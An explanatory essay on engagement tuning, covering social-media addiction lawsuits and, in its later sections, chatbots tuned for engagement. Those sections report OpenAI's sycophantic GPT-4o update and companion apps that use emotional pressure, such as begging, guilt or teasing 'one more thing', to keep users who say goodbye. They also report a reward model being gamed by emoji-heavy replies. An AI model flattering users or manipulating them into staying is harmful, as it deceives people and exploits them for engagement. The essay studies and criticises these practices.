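Most of the documents became public through lawsuits, or through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave thousands of pages to the *Wall Street Journal* and to American authorities in 2021. Lawyers drafting a complaint quote a sentence or two from a long document and often add their own account of what it means. News reports then tend to repeat that account as though the company had written it.

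### TikTok's 260 videos

In October 2024, more than a dozen American states sued TikTok over its effects on young people. Kentucky blacked out parts of its complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. They published the contents with NPR, the American public broadcaster.

The most quoted passage is about TikTok's finding that a person forms a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers added that a video can be as short as eight seconds, so an average user "is likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes. The lawyers introduced the word "addicted"; TikTok's figure was about habit. Their arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every video lasts only eight seconds. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take over two hours.

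The passage doesn't explain how TikTok arrived at the number. A company can get a figure like this by finding the amount of early use after which most new users keep coming back. People who like TikTok watch more videos and return more often, so reaching the 260th video may not be what made them return. The figure is still good evidence that TikTok studied how quickly its users formed habits.

The term "compulsive use" is TikTok's own. Its researchers noted that such use "correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including weaker memory, less empathy and more anxiety. This doesn't establish that TikTok harmed these users, since anxious people may watch more. The direction of causation matters less to the question of what TikTok knew, because its researchers believed that some people used the app compulsively and that those people were worse off.

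The complaint also describes a tool that asks teenagers to enter a passcode to continue after 60 minutes. In TikTok's tests, average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107, a drop of 1.4 per cent, which left the average 47 minutes above the limit. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16 per cent, although the participants were adults who had set their own limits. A project manager at TikTok wrote in a group chat, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and one TikTok document included a proposal to judge the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust.

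A single chat message can't settle what a company wanted, and a designer might reasonably want a timer to give people more control, whether or not they watch less. But public trust is an odd measure of control, and teenagers gained little control from a tool they mostly clicked past. TikTok's spokesman said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and he listed the default screen-time limit among the company's safety features. The charge of selective quotation is fair regarding the 35 minutes, but it doesn't account for the test results.

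### Meta's goals for time

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that he did not give his teams the goal of maximising time spent. At a trial in Los Angeles two years later, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out aims to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to set such goals and had since changed its approach.

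In early 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user, partly by showing fewer viral videos. He expected this to help the business in the long run, as sending fewer notifications did in Facebook's year-long test.

But Lanier also had a later document, from 2022, whose milestones for Instagram included an increase in daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that these were a way for senior managers to check how the company was doing, not goals. The difference is real, because staff work towards a goal and may never see a forecast. Finding out whether the 46 minutes were a goal or a forecast would require Meta's records of how it assessed and paid its teams.

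Businesses that sell advertising, including newspapers, ordinarily want more of people's time. The goals are more troubling given what the company knew about how it was getting that time. Court filings quote a Meta employee who worried that driving up the number of sessions encouraged teams to make the product more addictive "without providing much more value". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this would mean raising moreishness while leaving the value of each item roughly unchanged. The employee was describing a drift they disliked, so the message is better evidence of what someone at Meta noticed than of what Meta planned.

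### What Meta's researchers heard from teenagers

The most famous of Haugen's documents is a 2019 slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The heading, written by Meta's own researchers, was misleading because the figure covered only teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32 per cent of whom said that Instagram made them feel worse. Meta correctly pointed this out when the slide became public. It added that in the other eleven areas on the slide, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said that Instagram helped than said it hurt.

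Another presentation, more directly relevant to compulsive use, described teenagers as having an "addicts narrative" about Instagram, in which they spent too long on something they knew was bad for them and felt powerless to resist it. Meta answered that some of this research had relied on only 40 teenagers and was designed to look for negative experiences. The research is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many teenagers feel this way, but a few interviews are enough for a company to learn that some do.

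In one internal exchange that Lanier showed the jury, an employee likened Instagram to a drug and called the people who worked on it "basically pushers". People exaggerate in chats with colleagues, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the employees involved decided how Instagram worked. It would be weak evidence on its own, but much the same description appears, in sober language, in the interviews with teenagers.

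Lanier also told jurors about Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which he presented as proof that parental supervision does little to curb compulsive use. TechCrunch quoted the document as finding "little association" between parental and household factors and how attentive teenagers said they were to their social media use. Parents may supervise most closely when a child is already in trouble, which could hide any benefit of supervision. So the survey doesn't show that supervision fails, though it gave Meta reason to doubt that parents could solve the problem.

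### Project Mercury

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts that described a 2020 study, code-named Project Mercury, in which Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen tested the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project, and managers attributed the result to negative media coverage that participants had seen. One researcher objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another feared that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

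The school districts say Meta buried causal evidence of harm. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, since people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up. The same problem affects every deactivation trial, and it would have been a reason to run a better study.

In a sense Meta did, because in the same year it took part in the much larger election experiment, whose published results showed a small benefit from leaving Facebook. Meta therefore didn't suppress all evidence of this kind, although its agreement with the academics meant it couldn't have stopped them from reporting their findings. If the true effect in Mercury was about as small, the comparison with cigarettes is far-fetched. The decision to stop the research is more damaging, because a company that stops looking when the answer is unwelcome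 can't easily claim later that it didn't know.

### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube's best-documented goal, which was never secret, was to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. The company set the goal in 2012, with a deadline of the end of 2016, and met it in October 2016. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of the effort, described it in John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

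Goodrow also says that YouTube stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos. After three weeks, viewing time was down by half a per cent, but the company kept the change because it thought viewers were better off. Three months later, viewing had recovered and grown. Goodrow was an executive telling a success story, so he had good reason to include this episode. Still, it suggests that YouTube would accept a short-term loss of viewing time, at least when the loss was small.

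The trial in Los Angeles brought out less flattering material, including internal Google documents that likened some of the company's products to a casino. Like the remark about pushers, the comparison shows what came to someone's mind, but readers would need the surrounding pages to know whether the writer was recommending the casino as a model or warning against it. Google responded publicly that the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). That distinction matters little for the question of intent, because autoplay works the same way on a streaming platform.

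### What two juries decided

Two juries gave verdicts against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026, after hearing quite different cases.

In its lawsuit, New Mexico accused Meta of misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to fully disclose the dangers of social media addiction. According to PBS News, the case relied on undercover investigators who opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. At the trial, Meta's executives acknowledged "problematic use" but did not accept that social media addiction exists. The jury found against Meta on 24 March and set a penalty of $375 million. WTOP (2026) gives the maximum as $5,000 per violation, so the penalty would correspond to 75,000 violations at that rate. According to techyes' *Meta google instagram youtube social media addiction trial kgm jury decision* (2026), the jury found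 that Meta had broken the law willfully. That finding concerns Meta's state of mind about what it told the public, and does not establish that Meta designed its platforms to be compulsive.

The Los Angeles case was about the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that using them as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Hers was a bellwether case, one of a few that courts try first, out of thousands of similar lawsuits, to see how juries react. Fortune (2026) reported that Lanier compared the platforms to casinos and addictive drugs in his opening statement, while Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, stressed that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists.

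Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They found that both companies had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent even if they didn't mean to hit anyone. The jury could therefore reach its main finding without deciding that the companies intended to addict users.

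The jury's second finding, that the companies acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", comes closer to a finding of intent. Californian jurors need clear and convincing evidence of this to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. In California, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, even by someone who has no wish to hurt them. The jury could therefore have concluded that the companies knew of a danger to young users and carried on regardless, without deciding that anyone had aimed at compulsive use. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Kentucky social media settlement* describes the finding as one about the companies' intentional use of addictive features, which is not the legal test.

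The award came to $6 million:

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |

Jurors can say which question they answered but can't always explain their answer. The foreman told reporters that no one item had decided the case ("There wasn't a single piece of evidence"), and another juror said that Zuckerberg had changed his testimony a couple of times, which "didn't sit well with us" (Fox News, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't show how much weight a particular email deserves. The verdict itself deserves some weight, since these jurors heard weeks of evidence and saw witnesses answer for it. But they were judging one woman's history, and Meta objects that nobody can tie a teenager's mental health to a single app.

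### After March

Meta and YouTube asked the judge for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She refused on 9 June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). WJNO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube also appealed.

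No other plaintiff in the Los Angeles litigation has reached a verdict. The next, a boy from Florida, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection. Meta paid him nothing, Daily Journal reported. Two more plaintiffs, who blamed features such as endless scrolling and Snapchat's streaks, came to court in late October. Meta settled with one of them on 30 October, during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both the following Monday. A school district in Kentucky had already settled before its trial. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* breaks the payment down into $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok, and a little over $2 million from YouTube.

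These outcomes are very weak evidence about intent. A company might settle because its documents are damning, or because $9 million is less than it might lose before a hostile jury. A plaintiff might drop a claim because the case is weak, or because the other defendants have already paid enough.

The trial that could have most directly tested what Meta knew began in Oakland on 18 August. American states accused the company of having "knowingly designed and deployed harmful features" that drive children and teenagers to use its platforms compulsively (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Three years after filing, bipartisan trial begins against Meta for addictive features*, 2026). On the opening day, Schmidt did not dispute that some teenagers struggle to manage their time, and said he would concentrate on Meta's efforts to make its platforms safer (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was only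 advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final ruling, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta settled with the states for $17 billion eight days into the trial, before she could rule.

In September, a Texas judge, Cory Liu, decided without a jury that TikTok had intentionally misled the public about its safety standards (Stan, 2026, *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents*). News of a $100 million TikTok settlement and a finding of liability against Facebook followed two weeks later. *Facebook found liable as TikTok settles for $100m over user safety* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) describes these as cases about misleading consumers over safety and privacy. The Texas ruling, like New Mexico's, was about what a company said. States often sue over deception because consumer law gives them clear grounds for it, so these cases were unlikely to establish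 why a company built a feature.

### Design or speech?

Courts could also overturn the verdicts for reasons unrelated to what the companies intended. Section 230, an American law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The Los Angeles judge agreed that the claims were about "product design and other non-speech issues" and let them go to trial.

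Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) attacks this distinction, although its author, Mike Masnick, calls Meta a terrible company. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked, so any harm must come from the posts, which Section 230 covers. He also worries that other sites will be sued next, because every forum has to put its posts in some order, even if it only lists the newest first, and a small site could not afford to defend that choice in front of a jury. Masnick quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory".

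The paint example shows that features need content to hold anyone's attention, but not that they add nothing. Testing whether they add anything requires changing a feature while keeping the content the same. The Netflix experiment did this by turning autoplay off, and people's sessions got shorter.

Masnick and Goldman have a stronger case on ranking. Choosing which posts to show and in what order is close to what a newspaper editor does, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as speech protected by the First Amendment. The majority did not decide whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to how people behave and applies no content standards of its own. X's ranking network comes close to this, though employees still choose the weights. An appeal court could therefore accept claims about autoplay or streaks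 while rejecting claims about recommendations. If the jury based its verdict on both, the court might have to order a new trial.

Courts have so far mostly let the cases proceed. According to the California Attorney General's Office (2026), a court refused in June to end the states' lawsuit against Meta before trial, and Meta's Section 230 appeal was dismissed in August.

### What proof of aiming at the edge would look like

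A document would prove the most serious accusation only if it contained both an estimate of how much people will bear before they stop, switch something off or leave, and a decision to set the product just short of that point. Harrah's loss rules had a threshold and an action that it triggered. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues proposed a matchmaking method that estimated each player's risk of quitting, though only in a simulation.

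Meta's milestones for Instagram don't show that the company identified a point of aversion or aimed just below it. A company could plan to raise use from 40 minutes a day to 46 even if it thought people would happily stay for 60. The papers on compulsive use don't show this either, because someone who can't put an app down may be a long way from quitting it. TikTok's time-limit tool is slightly stronger evidence, since it let the company answer complaints about overuse while reducing use by 1.5 minutes a day. But the tool was meant to reassure parents and politicians at least as much as the teenagers using the app.

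The absence of such a document is only modest evidence that no company aimed at the edge. The plaintiffs' lawyers were looking for evidence of addiction and harm to children, so they had little reason to show a jury how many people turn off their notifications. A company could also have a policy that leads to the edge without anyone writing it down as a goal. Many firms use guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not make worse. A team that adopts every change that raises viewing time, unless retention falls, will keep increasing it until retention is about to fall. Routine records would reveal this: lists of experiments, the measures each had to pass, and the changes that teams rejected even though they raised use.

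Some of that material may still become public. The Los Angeles court has set two more trials for 2027, Daily Journal reports. Gonzalez Rogers has also rejected Meta's attempt to keep one workplace chat confidential under legal privilege, although Meta won most of its other privilege claims.

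## Are chatbots tuned in the same way?

Some chatbots are tuned in the same way. Chai and Meta have used experiments to tune their chatbots to keep people talking, and OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in 2025 when it trained the model partly on users' approval. A feed can only select from existing posts, but a chatbot produces new text for every message, so its maker can tune the wording itself, including the reply to someone trying to leave.

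### Choosing the reply that gets an answer

Chai runs an app on which people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these conversations longer. The company started with GPT-J, a language model, which is software that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It then trained a much smaller reward model, which scores each possible reply by how likely the user is to keep talking after it. Chai's logs already showed which replies people had answered, so the company didn't have to pay anyone to judge them.

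When a user sends a message on Chai, the chatbot drafts four replies and the app shows the one with the highest score. Small improvements in the replies can make conversations much longer. If each reply has a 90 per cent chance of getting an answer, the user sends ten messages on average. At 94 per cent, the average is nearly 17. Chai's largest reported gain in conversation length was 70 per cent.

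In a month-long test, Chai gave groups of new users different reward models and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A user's request for a different reply is a mild sign of annoyance. Tuning chatbots to avoid such requests raised retention about twice as much as tuning them to prolong conversations, although it barely made conversations longer. Results based on users' star ratings also suggest that avoiding annoyance increases use. Using a reward model to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7 per cent, while using one to seek the top rating lengthened them by only 1.2 per cent, which could be chance.

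These gains are hundreds of times larger than Kuaishou's, mainly because Chai's comparison group had no such tuning. They are also relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would have returned on day 30 anyway, a gain of 30 per cent means 13 did.

### Meta's characters

Meta has since gone further with the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions of the underlying model that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce high-scoring replies, whereas Chai's method only picks the best of several drafts. The main score came from a reward model that had learned from trained annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging. Other models predicted user behaviour, such as whether a user would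 answer within ten minutes, and helped to select training examples.

Meta compared each version with the one before it in a week-long A/B test, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much they used them, counting only those who used them at all.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, yet the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The model had learned to write replies that scored well but that people didn't care for, and many of them were full of emoji. Meta now tries to keep that rate below 65 per cent. The limit marks where the reward model's predictions stop being reliable. Meta did not estimate how much any user would put up with, so the limit is not a rule for staying short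 of the point of aversion.

Nie and colleagues also tracked preachy replies, needless refusals and walls of text, all of which annoy people. They reported no measure of whether users were glad of the time they spent.

### How approval teaches flattery

A company can also train a chatbot on whether people like its answers rather than on time spent. This still carries risks, because people like praise. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when compliments and good wishes are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to give such messages high scores. Meta therefore decided against using these predictions directly in reinforcement learning.

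OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, much as a feed combines predicted reactions. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

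An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is:

reward = main signal + (w × approval)

With w at 0.25, the frank answer scores higher, 0.925 to 0.825. With w at 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. The ranking changes at w = 0.5, although neither answer has become better or worse.

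The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what pleases them at the expense of the truth. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in an A/B test had liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, cites four who said that people with this version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

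OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained that it was showering them with praise. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and that these included the restored version.

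This is a well-documented case of drift. OpenAI had already published guidelines for the model to avoid sycophancy, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. But staff had warned the company, and it gave more weight to quantitative results.

It is less clear how close the flattery brought people to leaving. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether the extra daily visits would have lasted. The people who complained may not have been typical, and other users became very attached to GPT-4o's personality. When OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026, many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's daily users, still used GPT-4o every day.

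### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on chatbots and aversion. In records from three services, users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations, and the share was higher in longer conversations. A companion app therefore gets notice that a session is about to end, which a feed does not.

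To find out how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six of them. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the companion's reply, repeating the test 200 times for each app. On the five apps that sell companionship or entertainment, 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. It was zero on Flourish, an app designed for mental well-being.

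The researchers themselves judged the answers, using a broad definition of pressure. The most common kind, making up about a third of the total, was a remark that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also make out of politeness. The audit doesn't show what causes the behaviour. Chai, which had published its method of training on replies, had the lowest rate of the five, so the pressure may come more from the characters' instructions, or from the fiction that language models learn from, than from engagement training.

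The researchers then tested whether such answers work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six answers at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these answers and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

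| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for them and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

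All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral one did. The paper reports up to 14 times as much engagement, but that ratio is so high because the comparison group sent almost no messages. The largest increase was three to four messages, or about 80 seconds. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people with their own reasons to leave might have less patience.

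People were curious when the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, and everyone in that group who wrote back asked about it or otherwise showed interest. The other answers made some people angry, which led them to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. One participant asked whether it was threatening them. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing prolonged the chat just as much after five minutes with the chatbot as after fifteen, but people didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did after a neutral farewell.

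The last column of the table distinguishes ending a session from quitting the app. Begging and physical restraint delayed the end of the session and made people much more inclined to quit the app. The appeal to curiosity delayed the end of the session the most and had no measurable effect on their wish to quit. A company that tested all five tactics for session length and dropped any that hurt retention would keep the appeal to curiosity. It would be keeping people in sessions after they wanted to stop, and would see no reason in its test results to change.

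This conclusion depends on what people said after reading a single exchange about an imaginary app. A tactic that works once may annoy people when it is repeated, as notifications do. To find out, a company or an outside researcher would have to use the same tactic for months and record who actually left.

### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long randomised trial of ChatGPT's effects on people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describe its design. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

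According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the 981 participants did no better or worse with a voice than with text. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. But the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and let participants decide how much to use ChatGPT. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use made anyone lonelier.

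Other research is mixed. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion chatbot users, found no direct relationship between session length and loneliness. But longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was associated with loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that companions can relieve loneliness, including a study in which people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week. A short daily chat could help while hours of reliance do harm, but settling this would require a trial that assigned people to different amounts of use.

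OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It did so after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, sued the company in August 2025 over his death. Later that year, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time.

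### What OpenAI aims for and what it counts

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company's goal is not to hold people's attention, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also introduces reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

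The April episode is a strong objection to that last claim. Users were more likely to return daily to the flattering version, so a rise in return visits can come from flattery as well as usefulness.

OpenAI made its next default model, GPT-5, less validating, and experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer. MIT researchers found it much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Some users disliked the change. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI worried about losing people when it made the model less flattering, but it doesn't contradict the company's public position, since the target was for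 daily users, not hours of use.

Advertising has since given the company a new reason to want longer conversations. Extra messages from a subscriber use computing time without bringing in more money, but a longer chat on the free version leaves more room for adverts. OpenAI began showing adverts in early 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is at most a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, so the incentive was still weak, but it is growing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced larger adverts with pictures. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has trained its models to prolong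 conversations for advertisers.

### Laws on companions

American states have moved faster on companion chatbots than they did on feeds. Twelve had passed laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to software and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence.

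Washington's law is among the most specific. National Law Review lists excessive praise and prompting a child to come back for more support as examples of what the law restricts, and people can sue over violations. The Washington State Legislature's bill text also covers statements that discourage a minor from taking breaks. Adults must get a reminder every three hours that the companion chatbot isn't human, and minors every hour, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

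New York had no extra rules for minors until 28 October, when its governor signed a second law. It bans twelve categories of unsafe features for under-18s from 1 January 2027 and requires providers to check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the penalties can include shutting a chatbot down. California passed further laws in September that require independent audits of chatbots' risks to children. They also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

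A regulator could test for replies that discourage users from leaving much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times and counting such replies. Appeals to curiosity will be harder to police, because a chatbot that says it has one more thing to share is neither flattering users nor begging them to stay. Most of the engagement rules protect only minors, but the experiments on farewells found that adults stay too. The rules also mainly restrict what a chatbot tells a child, so a company may still be able to train on return visits if it filters out the worst replies. Colorado's law comes closer to restricting the training itself, since it covers "optimizing a response" that simulates emotional dependence.

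Lawsuits may reveal more about how companies choose between versions of a chatbot. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Levy reports that in October 2026, eight states sued it under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. If OpenAI has to hand over documents in those cases, its A/B test records would show whether it has again overruled its own testers' objections and released a model that brought people back more often.

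## Is such tuning wrong, and is it deliberate harm?

Making a product that people use more isn't wrong in itself. It becomes hard to defend when people use the product more because the company has made it harder to stop, and harder still when the company knows that they regret the time. Companies seem to want users' time and to tolerate their regret, so "deliberate harm" is usually the wrong term, but it is still a serious charge that a company knew about the regret and carried on.

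### Influence that people don't notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence on people's decisions. Applied to engagement, their argument has three premises:

1. A company manipulates people if it steers their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in ways they aren't aware of.
2. Companies that tune products for engagement do this.
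3. Manipulation wrongs people even if it costs them nothing, because it takes away some of their control over their own choices.

If all three are true, the tuning is wrong even if no one becomes depressed or loses sleep. Susser and colleagues think manipulation can cost people money, but that the "deeper, more insidious harm" is the threat to autonomy, a person's ability to decide for themselves.

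The second premise is the weakest. On this account, open temptation isn't manipulation. If a friend puts a cake in front of someone on a diet, the dieter knows what is going on, and the decision to eat it is still theirs. Netflix's autoplay is fairly open, since viewers can see that the next episode is about to start. The difficulty adjustments that EA said players might not detect are much better examples of hidden influence. Feeds are somewhere in between, because people know that a feed is personalised but can't see which predicted reaction put a post in front of them. The account also oddly implies that a company could stop manipulating people just by explaining a feature, even if they still found it as hard to stop using as before.

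*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) avoids this problem with an "indifference view", which doesn't require secrecy. On this view, influence is manipulative if the aim of showing people good reasons doesn't explain why someone chose that way of influencing them. A feed that picks posts because they hold attention therefore counts as manipulative, whereas purely accidental influence doesn't. The view can also apply to the function of a system, so nobody at the company needs to have had a manipulative thought.

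This account of manipulation seems too broad. Novelists also end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading. In an American Compass discussion, a writer similarly says that writers and Facebook both want people to stay with what they have made. Either a good deal of ordinary storytelling is manipulative, or some manipulation is harmless. Either way, critics need a further reason to object to the feed.

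### Helping to build one's own trap

Some business ethicists accuse social media companies of wrongful exploitation, which they define as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability for one's own ends in a way that disrespects the person. Here, the end is advertising income. Users are vulnerable partly because those already hooked have cravings, and partly because hardly anyone can avoid the internet. A recovering gambler can stay out of casinos, but someone who has given up Instagram still needs a phone, which constantly reminds them of it.

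The disrespect comes from the company using people's behaviour against them. Every time someone lingers on a video, they help the system learn what will hold them next time. A café that secretly makes a customer's coffee more addictive with every cup they buy is a closer comparison than cigarettes, which don't adapt to each smoker. These ethicists consider this more insulting than paternalism because the company doesn't care what is good for people, whereas a paternalistic government thinks it knows that better than they do.

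They also answer the objection that social media does a lot of good. People could keep in touch with friends and follow the news without streaks or endless feeds, so these benefits can't justify those features. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it holds even if no one is addicted.

The rest of the argument is less secure. Learning from people's behaviour isn't disrespectful in itself, since the same records let a feed drop subjects that bore or upset them. Any disrespect must lie in what the company trains the system to do. The argument is also about addiction, but most people who spend longer on a feed than they meant to aren't addicts. Their vulnerability is an ordinary lapse of self-control, and many respectable businesses profit from such lapses, such as a bakery with a good window display. A feed differs from the bakery mainly in that it adapts to each person and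 is within reach all day.

### The faulty GPS

James Williams worked at Google before writing about attention at the University of Oxford. In *The Faulty GPS*, Williams (2018) imagines a navigation device that takes its owner to the right place on the first trip, a few streets away on the second, and miles away on the third. Anyone would return it, but he thinks people put up with much the same thing from technology that guides their attention.

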